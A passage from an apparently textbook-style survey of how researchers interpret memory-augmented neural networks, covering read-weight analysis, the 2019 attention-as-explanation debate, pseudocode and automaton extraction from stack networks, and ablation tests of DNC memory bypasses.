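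The paper gives no accuracy for this decoder, which matters because a classifier returns some label for any vector, and this one was trained on written vectors, not keys. The diagram also omits labels from outside the episode, so readers can't see whether the decoder gave them any weight.

The decoder for another task, a block puzzle with up to six numbered blocks on a 3×3 board, came with a test. The DNC first receives several goals, each named by a letter and made up of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2". It then receives one letter and has to carry out that goal. The access plot shows it writing each goal to a run of slots, then reading the slots for the requested goal.

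Graves and colleagues identified the slots that the network read when the letter arrived in 800 episodes. They averaged the contents of those slots as of their last write, and trained a logistic regression to predict the network's moves from the average. On episodes held out from training, the regression got the first move right 89% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing from how often each move occurred. The network had written some of those slots about 60 steps before it moved. Graves and colleagues concluded that the network had already made its decision and stored it.

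The 89% accuracy is good evidence that the slots held information that largely determines the first move, but it is less clear that they held a *decision*. The right first move depends on the goal and the starting board, so if the slots contained traces of both, a classifier might work out a move that the network hadn't yet chosen. Logistic regression can do little computation of its own, which favours the interpretation of Graves and colleagues. But the natural baseline would be the same classifier applied to the raw goal and board, which is a much stronger baseline than guessing from move frequencies. Successful decoding also doesn't show that the network used the information.

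### Explaining contradictory scores

In 2018, researchers used read weights for a more practical purpose, to find out why a network did well on some questions and badly on others that looked no harder. The questions came from a dataset modelled on psychologists' tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what other people believe. In a typical story, Sally puts milk in the fridge and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to the cupboard. The question is then where the milk really is, where it was at the beginning, where Sally will look for it, or where Anne thinks Sally will look.

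*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) reports that a Memory Network did well on the reality question ("where is the milk?") but much worse on the beginning question ("where was the milk at the beginning?"). It also failed some combination of the belief questions. The gap between the first two is odd, since each can be answered from one stored sentence. The paper's hypothesis is that the reality question most resembles bAbI, a standard set of simple question-answering tasks. A network that always retrieves the latest sentence about the milk would answer the reality question correctly but not the beginning question.

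The score alone doesn't show whether a network read the wrong sentence or read the right one and then misused it. The read weights can help, because a Memory Network stores each sentence in its own slot. In *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) analysed these weights to reconcile the scores. They concluded that success on a question depended mainly on classifying which task it belonged to, and that this explained both the failures in testing and how well the network coped with new training conditions. On their account, the network's apparent partial skill at reasoning about beliefs was mostly skill at telling types of question apart.

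### Tracing slots in a recent language model

The DNC experiments used at most 512 slots. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) describes a memory with 262,144 slots, which is too many rows for a plot. The design starts from the key-value lookup tables that some language models already contain, but it also updates the table while the model is in use. After each chunk of text, a small gradient step changes the values the model has just looked up, so that a similar query will later retrieve something closer to the token that came next.

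Zhao and Jones listed the slots that the model read in one example, rather than plotting the whole memory. They hid five passkeys in about 4,000 tokens of text, let the model read the text four times, and asked it for one of them, the number 964876. Two of the model's twelve layers had this kind of memory, and each read its eight best-matching slots at every step, which gave 16 slots for each digit. For each slot, they listed the token last stored there and the text around it, and marked the slot as a hit if it held the correct next digit.

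Only 7 of the 16 slots were hits for the first digit. The others included a phrase about a bottle of water and a passkey from elsewhere in the text. Some slots in the trace contained passkeys that were not among the five in this text, presumably left over from earlier test items. For the second digit, 13 slots were hits, and for every later digit at least 10 were. The first digit is probably harder because the same word comes before every passkey, whereas for later digits the model can use the previous digit. The model got all six digits right.

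It can do this because combining the slots is somewhat like counting votes. If each of the 16 slots had an equal vote, the digit 9 would get 7/16, or about 44%, and would still win because the wrong slots would split the rest among several tokens. The real reads use unequal weights and add up vectors, and the rest of the model contributes too. Zhao and Jones call this a robust form of distributed storage.

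Saying "the model answered 9 because it read this slot" would be misleading even if the slot were a hit, since the model would probably have given the same answer without it. A wrong slot near the top of the list isn't evidence of a mistake either. The set of 16 slots explains the answer much better than any one of them, but the explanation also requires knowing how much each slot contributed, which a list of slots and hits doesn't show. The labels are also limited, because several tokens can write to the same slot in one update, leaving a blend that no single token describes.

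A gate determines how much of any read the model uses. If $\hat v$ is the vector from memory and $v$ is a vector computed without it, the memory layer passes on

$$o = g\,\hat v + (1-g)\,v$$

with $g$ between 0 and 1. Zhao and Jones found that when they added the memory to models with unrestricted attention over the whole context, the gates settled near zero. Such a model still looks up eight slots for every token, and a log would record every lookup. But a slot with a read weight of 0.9 and a gate of 0.02 supplies less than 2% of the mix.

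### Do attention weights explain predictions?

Even without a gate, a large read weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. Suppose that the output depends on a score $s = v \cdot r$, where $r$ is the read vector and $v$ is fixed. Then

$$s = \sum_i w_i\,(v \cdot M_i)$$

so each slot's contribution is its read weight multiplied by how much its content matters to the score. In the three-slot memory used earlier, with contents $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ and read weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, let $v = (0,1)$. The score is 0.3, of which the second slot contributes 0.2 and the third 0.1. The first slot has 70% of the read weight and contributes nothing.

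In 2019, language researchers had a well-known argument about whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. It concerned text classifiers and question-answering networks in which an LSTM turns each word into a vector and the network then takes a weighted average of the vectors, much as a soft read does. People often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reason for the prediction.

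Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights deserve this trust. They first compared them with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word (the gradient), and how much the output changes when the word is removed. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means that two measures put the words in the same order and 0 means no relation. On three bAbI tasks, which need one, two and three supporting facts, the average correlation between the weights and the gradient measure was only 0.23, 0.17 and 0.30. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to 0.66, 0.84 and 0.76. They suggest that the LSTM is the problem because its vector for one word can carry information from all the others, so a large weight on "waste" may not be about the word "waste".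 (The simpler encoder was markedly worse at answering questions, so the clearer weights came at a price.)

Next, Jain and Wallace changed the weights and left everything else alone. In one negative film review, the network had given the most weight to "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They found similar alternatives for many texts in all their datasets. If two very different sets of weights lead to the same output, they argued, neither can be presented as *the* reason for it. One exception was the task of detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few telltale words marked the positive cases and moving the weight off those words changed the answer.

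Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the comparison with other measures but dispute the argument from alternative weights. They point out that the network computes its weights with parts trained together with the rest of the network, and that Jain and Wallace cut that connection and then searched for new weights separately for each text. The network reduces a film review, which averages 179 words in the data, to one number, so it would be surprising if only one set of weights gave that number. They also hold that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

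They then ran their own tests, first forcing the network to weight all words equally. On two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Since the network doesn't need attention on those datasets, shuffling the weights there can't show much about attention in general. On the diabetes data, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

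Another test asked whether the weights are useful to a different network. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler one that looks at each word without its neighbours, and made it weight words as the LSTM network had. On the diabetes data it scored 0.753, compared with 0.404 with equal weights and 0.699 when it learned its own. They also trained a full network to imitate the original predictions while using weights as different as possible. The imitation worked, but its weights were poor guides for the simple network, which scored only 0.503 with them. (On a dataset about anaemia, the imitator's weights did as well as the originals.)

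The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that a network can reach similar predictions with quite different attention weights, though less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace had found, and they say this should worry anyone who wants one true account of how inputs led to outputs. The remaining dispute is largely about the meaning of "explanation". A *plausible* explanation gives a person a sensible reason for the output, and a *faithful* one describes what actually produced it. The experiment with the simple network shows that trained attention weights carry real information about which words matter to the task, but not that a particular word caused a particular prediction, which is what people usually want to learn from text coloured by attention weight. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) still used the 2019 results to argue that anyone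 who treats attention weights as explanations should check them against the model's behaviour.

### What this means for read weights

A soft read is the same operation as this kind of attention, so the same worry applies, but how serious it is depends on the task and the design. It is least serious for copying, where each slot holds a different random vector that the network must reproduce exactly, so shifting the weight to the next slot would normally produce the wrong output. It is much more serious when a network reads dozens of slots and reduces them to a yes or no, because many different sets of weights can lead to the same answer. It is also much more serious when the slots hold similar vectors. If every slot holds the same vector $m$, the read is $m$ whatever the weights are.

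The controller matters as the encoder did in Jain and Wallace's work, because an LSTM controller also mixes earlier inputs into what it writes. A Memory Network encodes each sentence as a separate vector, which is closer to the encoder that gave correlations of 0.66 to 0.84. Its read weights are therefore probably a better guide to which sentences mattered, although those correlations may not carry over exactly.

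In networks such as the NTM, reads affect later writes, so changing one weight and looking only at the next output could miss an effect that appears 50 steps later. The 2019 experiments didn't have this problem because their text classifiers read once and then answer.

### One run, and a reader who expects a pattern

The NTM's copy plot comes from a single test sequence. For the DNC, Graves and colleagues trained 20 networks per experiment from different random starting points, but an access plot can show only one of them at a time. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments suggest that the choice of network can matter. When they trained the same classifier from eight random starting points, the attention weights stayed much the same on film-review sentences but varied a good deal on hospital notes without diabetes. Some researchers average plots over many runs before they form a hypothesis, which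 requires a way to match slots across runs.

People also choose which run to show and know roughly what they hope to find. To illustrate when their model relies on its memory, Zhao and Jones plotted its gate values over the Wikipedia article on Sakana AI, the company where they work. In the higher of the two memory layers, the gate opened most for rare names, including Jones's own, and they interpret this as the model detecting novelty. That's reasonable, and the model hadn't seen the topic in training. But names in an encyclopedia article are also capitalised and tend to cluster in certain sentences, so a plot of one article can't show whether the gate responds to novelty or to these other features.

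The DNC's shortest-path task is a stronger example. After watching a visualisation of the memory, Graves and colleagues suggested that the network explored outwards from the start and end stations until it found a connecting path. This resembles bidirectional search, a textbook method that always finds a shortest path if it is carried out correctly and given enough steps. On the Underground map, the network found a shortest path 55.3% of the time. It may have been carrying out this search with frequent errors, or doing something that only looks like it.

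One remedy is to turn the impression into a formula and compare its predictions with the log. Graves and colleagues did this in the 2014 paper for a sorting task, in which each vector arrived with a priority and the NTM had to output the vectors in order of priority. The plots suggested to them that the network used the priority to choose where to write, so that reading the slots in sequence would return the vectors already sorted. They fitted a linear function from priority to slot and plotted its predictions beside the slots the network actually used. The two plots match closely, but Graves and colleagues judged the match by eye and gave no figure for the error.

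## Inferring the learned algorithm and checking it

"Neural Turing Machines" reports an early test of a guess about a learned algorithm. The network had to output the 16 highest-priority vectors out of 20. The number 16 was chosen to see whether it would sort with a binary heap, a tree structure that programmers often use. The plots pointed to a simpler method, in which the network uses each vector's priority to choose the memory slot where it writes that vector. The test fitted a linear function from priority to slot in a sorting run.

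The close match between the line and the log is evidence for this, because a straight line has only two adjustable numbers and could hardly have matched 20 writes that followed a quite different rule. But the designers compared the line with the same writes they had fitted it to, and they tested only where the vectors went, not what the slots held. The line also can't be the whole algorithm. Even if it spread the priorities evenly over all 128 slots, it would send at least two vectors to the same slot for about four inputs in five. Either the network has another way to keep such vectors apart, or it makes mistakes on them.

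In 2019, Wang and colleagues turned this kind of test into a general procedure. They criticised earlier work for stopping at a strategy guessed from plots of single cases. They wrote the guessed strategy as pseudocode, worked out what each memory slot should contain at each step if the pseudocode was right, and compared that with the slot's actual contents.

### One controller with two kinds of memory

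Wang and colleagues connected the same kind of LSTM controller to either a *tape* (their name for the NTM's memory matrix) or a stack. At each step, the stack network's controller can pop several items and then push one new item or none. These actions are soft, as in Joulin and Mikolov's stack.

The first task was to reverse a sequence of random nine-bit vectors. Training sequences had up to five vectors and test sequences up to ten, and an output counted as correct only if every vector was right. Both networks handled the longer sequences, but the stack network learned faster.

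Wang and colleagues then ran the trained networks on 500 sequences of the same length and averaged the logs. For the tape, they plotted the average position of each read and write:

$$p_t = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} i\, w_{t,i}$$

where $w_{t,i}$ is the weight on slot $i$ at step $t$. This number is easy to plot, but it hides how sharp the access was. Half the weight on slot 4 and half on slot 6 gives an average position of 5, and so does all the weight on slot 5. It also misleads where the memory wraps around. In a 20-slot memory, slots 19 and 0 are neighbours, but half the weight on each gives an average position of 9.5.

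The positions moved one way during the input and the opposite way during the output. The controller's *gates*, internal switches that decide what an LSTM keeps and discards, also changed abruptly at the marker that ends the input. From these plots, Wang and colleagues inferred the following strategy for the tape:

1. Start writing at slot 17.
2. Write each input vector to the current slot and move forward one slot, going from slot 19 to slot 0.
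3. At the end marker, place the read position on the last slot written, which is slot $(17 + L - 1) \bmod 20$ for a sequence of length $L$.
4. Output the content of that slot and move back one slot, $L$ times in all.

The network writes five vectors to slots 17, 18, 19, 0 and 1 and reads them back from slots 1, 0, 19, 18 and 17. The stack strategy is shorter: push every input, then output the top item and pop it until the sequence is finished.

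Step 3 of the tape pseudocode doesn't explain how the read position reaches the last slot. The controller might count the inputs, move the read position along with the write position, or search by content for the latest vector. A repeated vector in the sequence could make a search by content go wrong but wouldn't affect counting. The pseudocode also implies that a 21st vector would overwrite the first, which tests on sequences of up to ten vectors can't confirm.

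### Comparing slot contents with the pseudocode

The check has four steps:

1. Choose one slot and one time step, and collect the slot's content at that step from all 500 runs.
2. Label each of these vectors with the value that the pseudocode predicts for it.
3. Draw the vectors as points on a plane with *t-SNE*, a method that places similar vectors close together.
4. See whether points with the same label form separate clusters.

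For the reversal task, the 500 sequences contained only the binary forms of the numbers 1 to 9, which gives nine possible labels. According to the pseudocode, slot 19 should hold the third vector once it has arrived. If it does, runs in which the third vector was 7 should form one cluster and runs in which it was 8 another. If the slot held the second vector instead, the third-vector labels would be scattered across the clusters, because the vectors in a sequence are independent. Wang and colleagues found compact clusters for the labels their pseudocode predicted. For comparison, they also show deliberately wrong labels, which are mixed across the clusters.

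They designed their second task so that this check would work on it too. The network had to evaluate arithmetic expressions without brackets, such as 8 + 6 × 3 / 2 − 4, where / stands for the remainder after division and every intermediate result is taken modulo 10. So 6 × 3 gives 8, the remainder of 8 divided by 2 is 0, 8 + 0 gives 8, and 8 − 4 gives the answer, 4. Because every intermediate value is a digit from 0 to 9, a few hundred expressions supply plenty of examples of each digit.

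Training expressions had up to 14 plus or minus signs and test expressions up to 20. As the number of these signs grew, accuracy fell quickly for the tape network and for two networks without external memory, an LSTM and a simpler recurrent network. Only the stack network avoided this drop, so Wang and colleagues analysed it using 500 expressions with the same pattern of operators as the example. At each plus or minus sign, the probability of a push dropped to zero and the expected number of pops rose to about three. Plots of the average stack contents suggested that the network pushes something at every × or / and empties the stack at the end of each term.

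In the strategy they inferred, the controller keeps a running total, a saved copy of the previous total, the term it is working on and the latest operators. It follows three rules:

- **At a number**, it reads the top of the stack. If it finds a term and an operator there, it applies the operator to that term and the new number. Otherwise the number starts a new term. It then saves the running total, adds or subtracts the term, empties the stack and pushes the new total.
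- **At × or /**, it goes back to the saved total and pushes the current term together with the operator.
- **At + or −**, it remembers the sign and empties the stack.

Applied to 8 + 6 × 3 / 2 − 4, the rules give:

| Step | Input | Current term | Saved total | Running total | Top of the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | + | 8 | 0 | 8 | empty |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
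| 4 | × | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 and × |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | / | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 and / |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | − | 0 | 8 | 8 | empty |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

At step 3 the strategy immediately adds 6 to 8, which gives 14, or 4 modulo 10. The × at step 4 shows that the 6 belongs to a longer term, so the strategy returns the total to 8 and keeps the 6 on the stack. After every number, the running total is the correct value of the expression so far. Cluster plots for two of the predicted stack contents supported the idea that the network uses this strategy.

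### What the clusters leave open

Anyone reading a t-SNE plot has to judge by eye whether the clusters are clear enough, and the plot's appearance depends partly on the t-SNE settings. A classifier trained on some of the runs and tested on the others, like the one that predicted the DNC's first move in the block puzzle, would have given a numerical score instead. The published plots also show only four successful clusterings for reversal and two for arithmetic, a small share of the values that the pseudocode predicts.

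The check assumes that a network stores equal values as similar vectors. But a network could store a total of 8 differently depending on how it reached that total, and a correct hypothesis might then fail. A wrong or incomplete hypothesis might also pass. For example, if a slot holds mostly the third vector with faint traces of the first two, its content will still cluster by the third.

As with the DNC's decoders, finding a value in a slot doesn't show that the network uses it. The arithmetic pseudocode contains an example. After each number, the strategy pushes the running total onto the stack, but no later step reads it back. A plus or minus sign removes it, while a × or / covers it with another item, and the next number then clears both. The slot holding the total could produce clear clusters even though changing its content would not affect the answer. Testing whether a stored value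 matters therefore requires changing it and checking whether the answer changes.

The pseudocode also makes it unclear why the stack helped. As written, it never puts more than two items on the stack, however long the expression is, and everything it keeps track of takes one of a small number of values. An LSTM could in principle do all this in its hidden state, but the LSTM in the same experiment failed on long expressions. Perhaps the stack made it easier for the network to learn a strategy that doesn't strictly need a stack, or perhaps the pseudocode leaves out something the network does. All 500 expressions in the analysis have only two plus or minus signs, so they can't show whether the network does the same thing on expressions with 20.

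### Do stack networks learn the textbook method?

A *pushdown automaton*, a machine from the theory of computation, can reverse strings and match brackets exactly, so researchers don't need to invent pseudocode for these tasks. It has a finite set of states and a stack of symbols. At each step, its state, the input symbol and the top of the stack determine its next state and whether it pushes or pops. If a stack network worked exactly like a particular pushdown automaton, a short table of rules would predict its output on every input.

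Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, looked at how often training leads to such a strategy. Each item on their stack has a strength between 0 and 1. A pop removes strength from the top down, and a read adds the top items, weighted by strength, until the weights total 1. If the top item $a$ has strength 0.3 and the item $b$ below it has 0.9, the read returns $0.3a + 0.7b$. A pop of strength 0.5 then removes all of $a$ and leaves $b$ with 0.7.

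They used two controllers, an LSTM and a simple *linear* controller with no hidden state. The linear controller has to put anything it wants to remember on the stack. They trained ten networks for each combination of task and controller, then tested them on strings roughly twice as long as those in training. The median accuracies were:

| Task | Linear controller, stack | LSTM controller, stack | LSTM, no stack |
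|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 100.0% | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| Predicting closing brackets | 80.3% | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Evaluating logical formulas | 91.2% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Choosing between "has" and "have" | 68.8% | 88.8% | 88.2% |

On the reversal task, the linear controller learned the textbook strategy, and plots show it pushing a copy of each input and then popping the copies to produce the output. In a variant where the output included only two of the four possible symbols, it pushed only those two. Not every run succeeded, and the worst of the ten scored 49.3%. With an LSTM controller, the network pushed and popped in much the same way throughout, whatever the input. Hao and colleagues infer that it was bypassing the stack by relying on its hidden state, and the near-identical scores with and without a stack are consistent with this.

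A network can score well using the wrong method, as happened on the bracket task. The strings contained round and square brackets, and the network had to predict which type would close next. The linear controller with a stack had a median accuracy of 97.0% in training, but the plots show that it never popped anything. Instead, it overwrote the top of the stack with whatever it needed for the next prediction, and its accuracy fell to 80.3% on longer strings.

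Without a stack, the same controller still got 71.8% in training, and simple guessing accounts for nearly all of this. In the training data, 43.8% of opening brackets close immediately, so a network can get these right by matching the bracket it has just seen. Always predicting a square bracket for the rest gets about half of them right:

$$0.438 + 0.5 \times 0.562 = 0.719$$

Hao and colleagues attribute the shortage of textbook strategies to how training works. Few training examples need the whole stack, and a network can improve gradually by making better use of unstructured memory. A stack strategy works only once all its parts are in place, so gradient descent cannot approach it gradually and has to find it partly by luck.

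Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) had much more success with brackets in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*. A *Dyck language* is the set of correctly nested strings with a given number of bracket types. Counting is enough to recognise these strings when there is one bracket type, but not when there are two. For example, "( [ ) ]" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets of each type, but they are nested incorrectly.

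Suzgun and colleagues trained on strings of up to 50 brackets and tested on strings of 52 to 100. With two bracket types, an ordinary LSTM never got more than 4.1% of the test strings right, whereas the standard version of their stack network scored at least 99.96% in all ten runs. The training may explain the contrast with Hao and colleagues' results. Suzgun and colleagues used 5,000 strings instead of 800, and at every step their networks had to predict every symbol that could legally come next.

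In a simplified NTM built to show how such a network works, each of the 104 memory entries is a single number, so a plot can show the entire memory. The network reads and changes only the first entry, but it can shift all the entries left or right. In the run shown, the network responds to either kind of opening bracket by shifting the entries right and putting a new number at the front. For either kind of closing bracket, it shifts them left again, which brings back the previous number. A special value of about 0.45 marks the bottom of the stack, so the network can detect when no bracket is open.

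The plot also shows that the network moves the last entry to the front for "(" but discards it for "[". These operations have the same effect as long as the last entry is zero, so the inserted number must record which bracket is open.

This is a convincing account of the network in the plot, but the claim that these models "emulate" pushdown automata covers more than that one network. Suzgun and colleagues note that some of the others learned more complex representations. Across ten runs of the cut-down NTM, accuracy on the longer strings ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 99.91%, so another network of the same design may not have learned anything like a pushdown automaton. Memory entries with more than one number often improved accuracy but made the plots harder to interpret.

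Suzgun and colleagues' networks could usually recognise a string followed by its mirror image when the two halves used different letters, but only 3 of 90 runs succeeded when both halves used the same letters. They guessed that the letters in the second half were interfering with the network. To test this, they replaced the second half of the input with a row of identical filler symbols and had the network output the mirror image itself. Most versions of the network succeeded in most runs, which supports the guess. However, the original task also became easy when each memory entry held five numbers instead of one, so the earlier failures may have happened because a single number held too little information.

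### Extracting an automaton from the network

More than two decades before these studies, Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993), in *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*, built an automaton from the trained network and ran it, rather than only comparing the network with an automaton.

The stack in their network holds input symbols, each with a length between 0 and 1. At every step the controller produces an action between −1 and 1, where a positive number pushes that much of the current symbol and a negative number pops that much from the top. To extract an automaton, they:

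1. round each action to −1 (pop), 0 (do nothing) or 1 (push);
2. run the network on strings that it classifies correctly, collect the controller's states and group similar ones into clusters, with each cluster becoming one state of the automaton (or simply round the value of each neuron);
3. start from the initial state and an empty stack, try every input symbol, note the resulting state and action, and repeat from each new combination until no more appear;
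4. merge states that behave alike.

Computability limits the last step, because no procedure can decide for every pair of pushdown automata whether they accept the same strings. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only automata that push or pop at most one symbol per input. They then treat each combination of input, stack top and action as a single input symbol, which reduces the problem to automata without a stack, whose states can be merged by a standard method.

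For balanced brackets, the training set contained only 50 strings of up to eight symbols. The trained network classified every string of up to 20 symbols correctly but made mistakes on longer ones, because small errors in the actions added up. The rounded version made no mistakes in a test on random strings of 50 to 100 symbols. The extracted automaton pushes at every opening bracket and pops at every closing one. It has four states, two of which it uses only to check that the stack is empty at the end.

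A harder task was to recognise a string of *a*s and *b*s, followed by a *c* and then the same string backwards. The network learned this only after Sun and colleagues changed its design and gave it hints during training about when a string could no longer be valid. It then misclassified 4 of the 29,523 strings of up to nine symbols. One of them was "ababcbaba", which is valid. At the seventh symbol, the network read a mixture of 0.65 *a* and 0.35 *b* from the stack instead of a whole *a*. It therefore popped only 0.28 of a symbol rather than a whole one, and it rejected the string because too much remained on the stack at the end. After rounding, it classified all 21.5 million strings of up to 15 symbols correctly.

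Sun and colleagues note that even this perfect score doesn't prove that the rounded network has the right rules, since it could still fail on string number 21,523,360, so they also extract the automaton. They report that the extracted automata for all three languages are identical or equivalent to those underlying the training data, which shows that the rules are right for strings of any length.

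The automaton is more accurate than the network it came from. Someone who wants a correct program can use the automaton instead, but it gives wrong predictions of the network's behaviour on exactly the long strings where the network fails. The pseudocode for the copying NTM likewise fails to predict the network's errors at length 120. To predict failures, an explanation would have to keep the small errors that rounding removes.

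The method was also easier to apply because Sun and colleagues used controllers with only three to five state neurons and a stack that held copies of the input symbols, which needed no decoding. An LSTM controller with 100 units that writes vectors in an encoding it has learned would produce far more states to cluster, and those states might not form clusters at all.

Researchers can avoid having to infer a network's strategy by supplying one in the training data. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (Paaßen, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) describes a fixed recurrent network that feeds a trained classifier, which picks one memory slot, or none, at each step. The first visit to a slot writes to it and every later visit reads it, with no soft weights. The training data must include examples of when to use the memory, so the intended strategy is known before training. Paaßen and colleagues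 prove that, under certain conditions, such a network can imitate any finite automaton. The proof covers what the design can do, but a particular trained network could still depart from its training examples.

### Language, where no textbook algorithm exists

Ordinary sentences are a harder case, because there is no agreed algorithm to compare a network with. But linguists largely agree on how words group into phrases, and the order of pushes and pops might reflect that grouping. Merrill, Khazan and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Finding Syntactic Representations in Neural Stacks*, using stack networks trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles.

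In one version, the network always popped with strength 1 and could push with a strength between 0 and 4. It pushed with a strength of about 0.5 at nouns and usually more than 2.5 at verbs. Verbs that take an object, such as "eat", got stronger pushes than verbs that don't, and prepositions also got strong pushes. Merrill and colleagues suggest that a strong push marks the start of a phrase that the network predicts will continue.

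The analysis turns push strengths into a tree by splitting the sentence at the word with the strongest push, then doing the same within each part. Suppose the words of "cats eat fresh fish" get strengths of 0.5, 3.0, 0.4 and 0.5. The first split, at "eat", separates "cats" from "eat fresh fish". Within the second part, "fresh fish" stays together as the object of "eat". The result is [cats [eat [fresh fish]]], which is how a linguist would group the words.

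Merrill and colleagues compared the trees with trees that experts had drawn for newspaper sentences, using an F1 score on which 100 would mean identical groupings. The trees built from push strengths scored 31.2. Trees that always branch to the right, which need no information about the sentence, scored 13.1. Trees built from the pops, with the push strength fixed, scored only 16.0. In earlier work, a network designed to find such structure had reached 37.4.

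So the push strengths carry some information about grammar, but a score of 31.2 is far from a full parse, and the information may be simpler than a tree. A rule that assigned a fixed strength to each type of word, high for verbs and prepositions and low for adjectives, might produce similar trees without representing the sentence as a whole. Merrill and colleagues give no score for such a rule, but they suspect that something like it causes one common error, in which phrases that start with a preposition are placed too high in the tree.

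It is also unclear how much the network gains from the stack. It was slightly worse at predicting the next word than an LSTM without a stack (a perplexity of 92.8 against 91.7, where lower is better). The stack seemed to help on a narrower task, deciding whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The best stack network was right 85.6% of the time when four other nouns stood between the subject and the verb, compared with 78.6% for the LSTM, but the two were practically equal over all sentences. *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?* (2025) uses an LSTM with a stack that has the same kind of push and pop strengths, so the tree-building method could be tried on more recent networks.

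In translation, an NTM's learned algorithm can be compared with another neural network instead of an automaton or a grammar. In an *attentional encoder-decoder*, a standard translation system of the 2010s, one part of the network stores a vector for each word of the source sentence, and another part attends to these vectors while producing the translation. The design fixes what is stored and where. An NTM has to learn this, and Collier and Beel (2019), in *Memory-Augmented Neural Networks for Machine Translation*, found that it learned almost the same storage scheme.

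Their NTM received a sentence one word at a time, then an end marker, and had to output the translation. It learned to use its location-based shift to write each word to the next slot. It then moved through those slots again as it produced the translation, much as attention moves through the source sentence. On this second pass, it found the slots by their content, although it could have used the shift again. On Vietnamese to English, all the systems scored within 0.7 points of one another on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. On Romanian to English, the networks that relied only on external memory scored 1.5 to 1.9 points lower than the encoder-decoder.

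The evidence for the shared algorithm is a set of access plots for one Romanian sentence. Collier and Beel say this sentence is typical, but they picked the first test sentence that both systems translated identically, and the systems might differ more on sentences they translate differently. A match with a pushdown automaton, which is a complete set of rules, would also explain more than this comparison does, because an encoder-decoder is another trained network whose choice of words still needs explaining.

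One clear difference in the plots is that, while producing the translation, the NTM also writes to the slots it has read, which an encoder-decoder cannot do. Collier and Beel suggest that it may be marking words as finished so that it doesn't translate them twice. The plots are equally consistent with writes that have no effect on the network's later behaviour. Blocking those writes and counting how often the network then repeats itself would help to distinguish these explanations.

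## Removing or isolating the memory to test whether it is used

Blocking the extra writes of the translation NTM would be an *ablation*, which means removing part of a network and measuring what changes. An ablation can test whether the answer depends on the memory at all. The answer may not depend on it, because most of these networks have a bypass, a path from input to output that skips the memory.

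### Why training can favour the bypass

In a DNC, the output at step $t$ is a sum of two parts and a constant:

$$y_t = W_h h_t + W_r r_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the controller's output, $r_t$ is what the network reads from memory, and $W_h$ and $W_r$ are learned matrices. The first term is the bypass.

Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, trained several DNCs on the bAbI question-answering tasks with the same settings but different random starting weights. Some learned to answer new questions, while others only memorised the training examples. Franke and colleagues suspect that the bypass around the memory is the cause. It gives the controller a direct training signal, so the controller soon learns to answer as well as it can by itself. The memory returns mostly noise at first, so the network could learn to ignore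 it.

The training equations make this plausible. If $\delta$ is the error at the output, gradient descent changes $W_h$ in proportion to $-\delta h_t^\top$ and $W_r$ in proportion to $-\delta r_t^\top$. Early in training, $r_t$ has little to do with the right answer, so the changes to $W_r$ from different examples mostly cancel out, while the changes to $W_h$ add up because the controller's output depends directly on the input. The error signal that trains the network in what to store and where to look also passes through $W_r$, so it stays weak while $W_r$ is small. As the controller's own answers improve, $\delta$ shrinks, leaving less error to train the memory. However, Franke and colleagues call their explanation an assumption and report no measurements of these signals.

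### Answers from the memory alone

Because the output is a sum, one can drop the bypass term from a trained network and see what it answers from memory alone. Franke and colleagues compared these answers with the full output. Networks in which the memory had a strong influence tended to perform well, and in the runs that failed to converge it had almost none. (They describe this result in words and give no figures.)

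The test is simple but can mislead. Suppose the right answer is "kitchen" and the two terms give these scores:

| | kitchen | garden | office |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the controller | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| From the memory | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The full network answers correctly, but the memory alone gives "office" and the controller alone gives "garden", both of which are wrong. The correct answer therefore depends on both parts, even though the memory fails by itself.

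The two terms are also not fully separate. The controller receives the previous read as an input, so the bypass can carry information read from memory one step earlier. In these experiments, a question mark ends the question and another symbol then requests the answer. A network could read the fact from memory at the question mark and output it through the bypass at the next step, and the memory-only test would miss this. The test could also credit memory with an answer that the controller computed without it. A DNC writes before it reads within each step, so the controller could compute the answer, write it to a slot and read it straight back. Blocking all reads throughout the story would reveal the first case, and wiping the slots just before the question would reveal the second.

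In the same analysis, the DNC used only content-based reading at answer time, and following the links between successive writes had little effect. Franke and colleagues saw no meaningful pattern in the gates that control writing and freeing memory slots.

### Weakening or closing the bypass

Their remedy, *bypass dropout*, multiplies the controller's contribution by a vector $d$ of random zeros and ones during training:

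$$y_t = W_h (h_t \odot d) + W_r r_t + b$$

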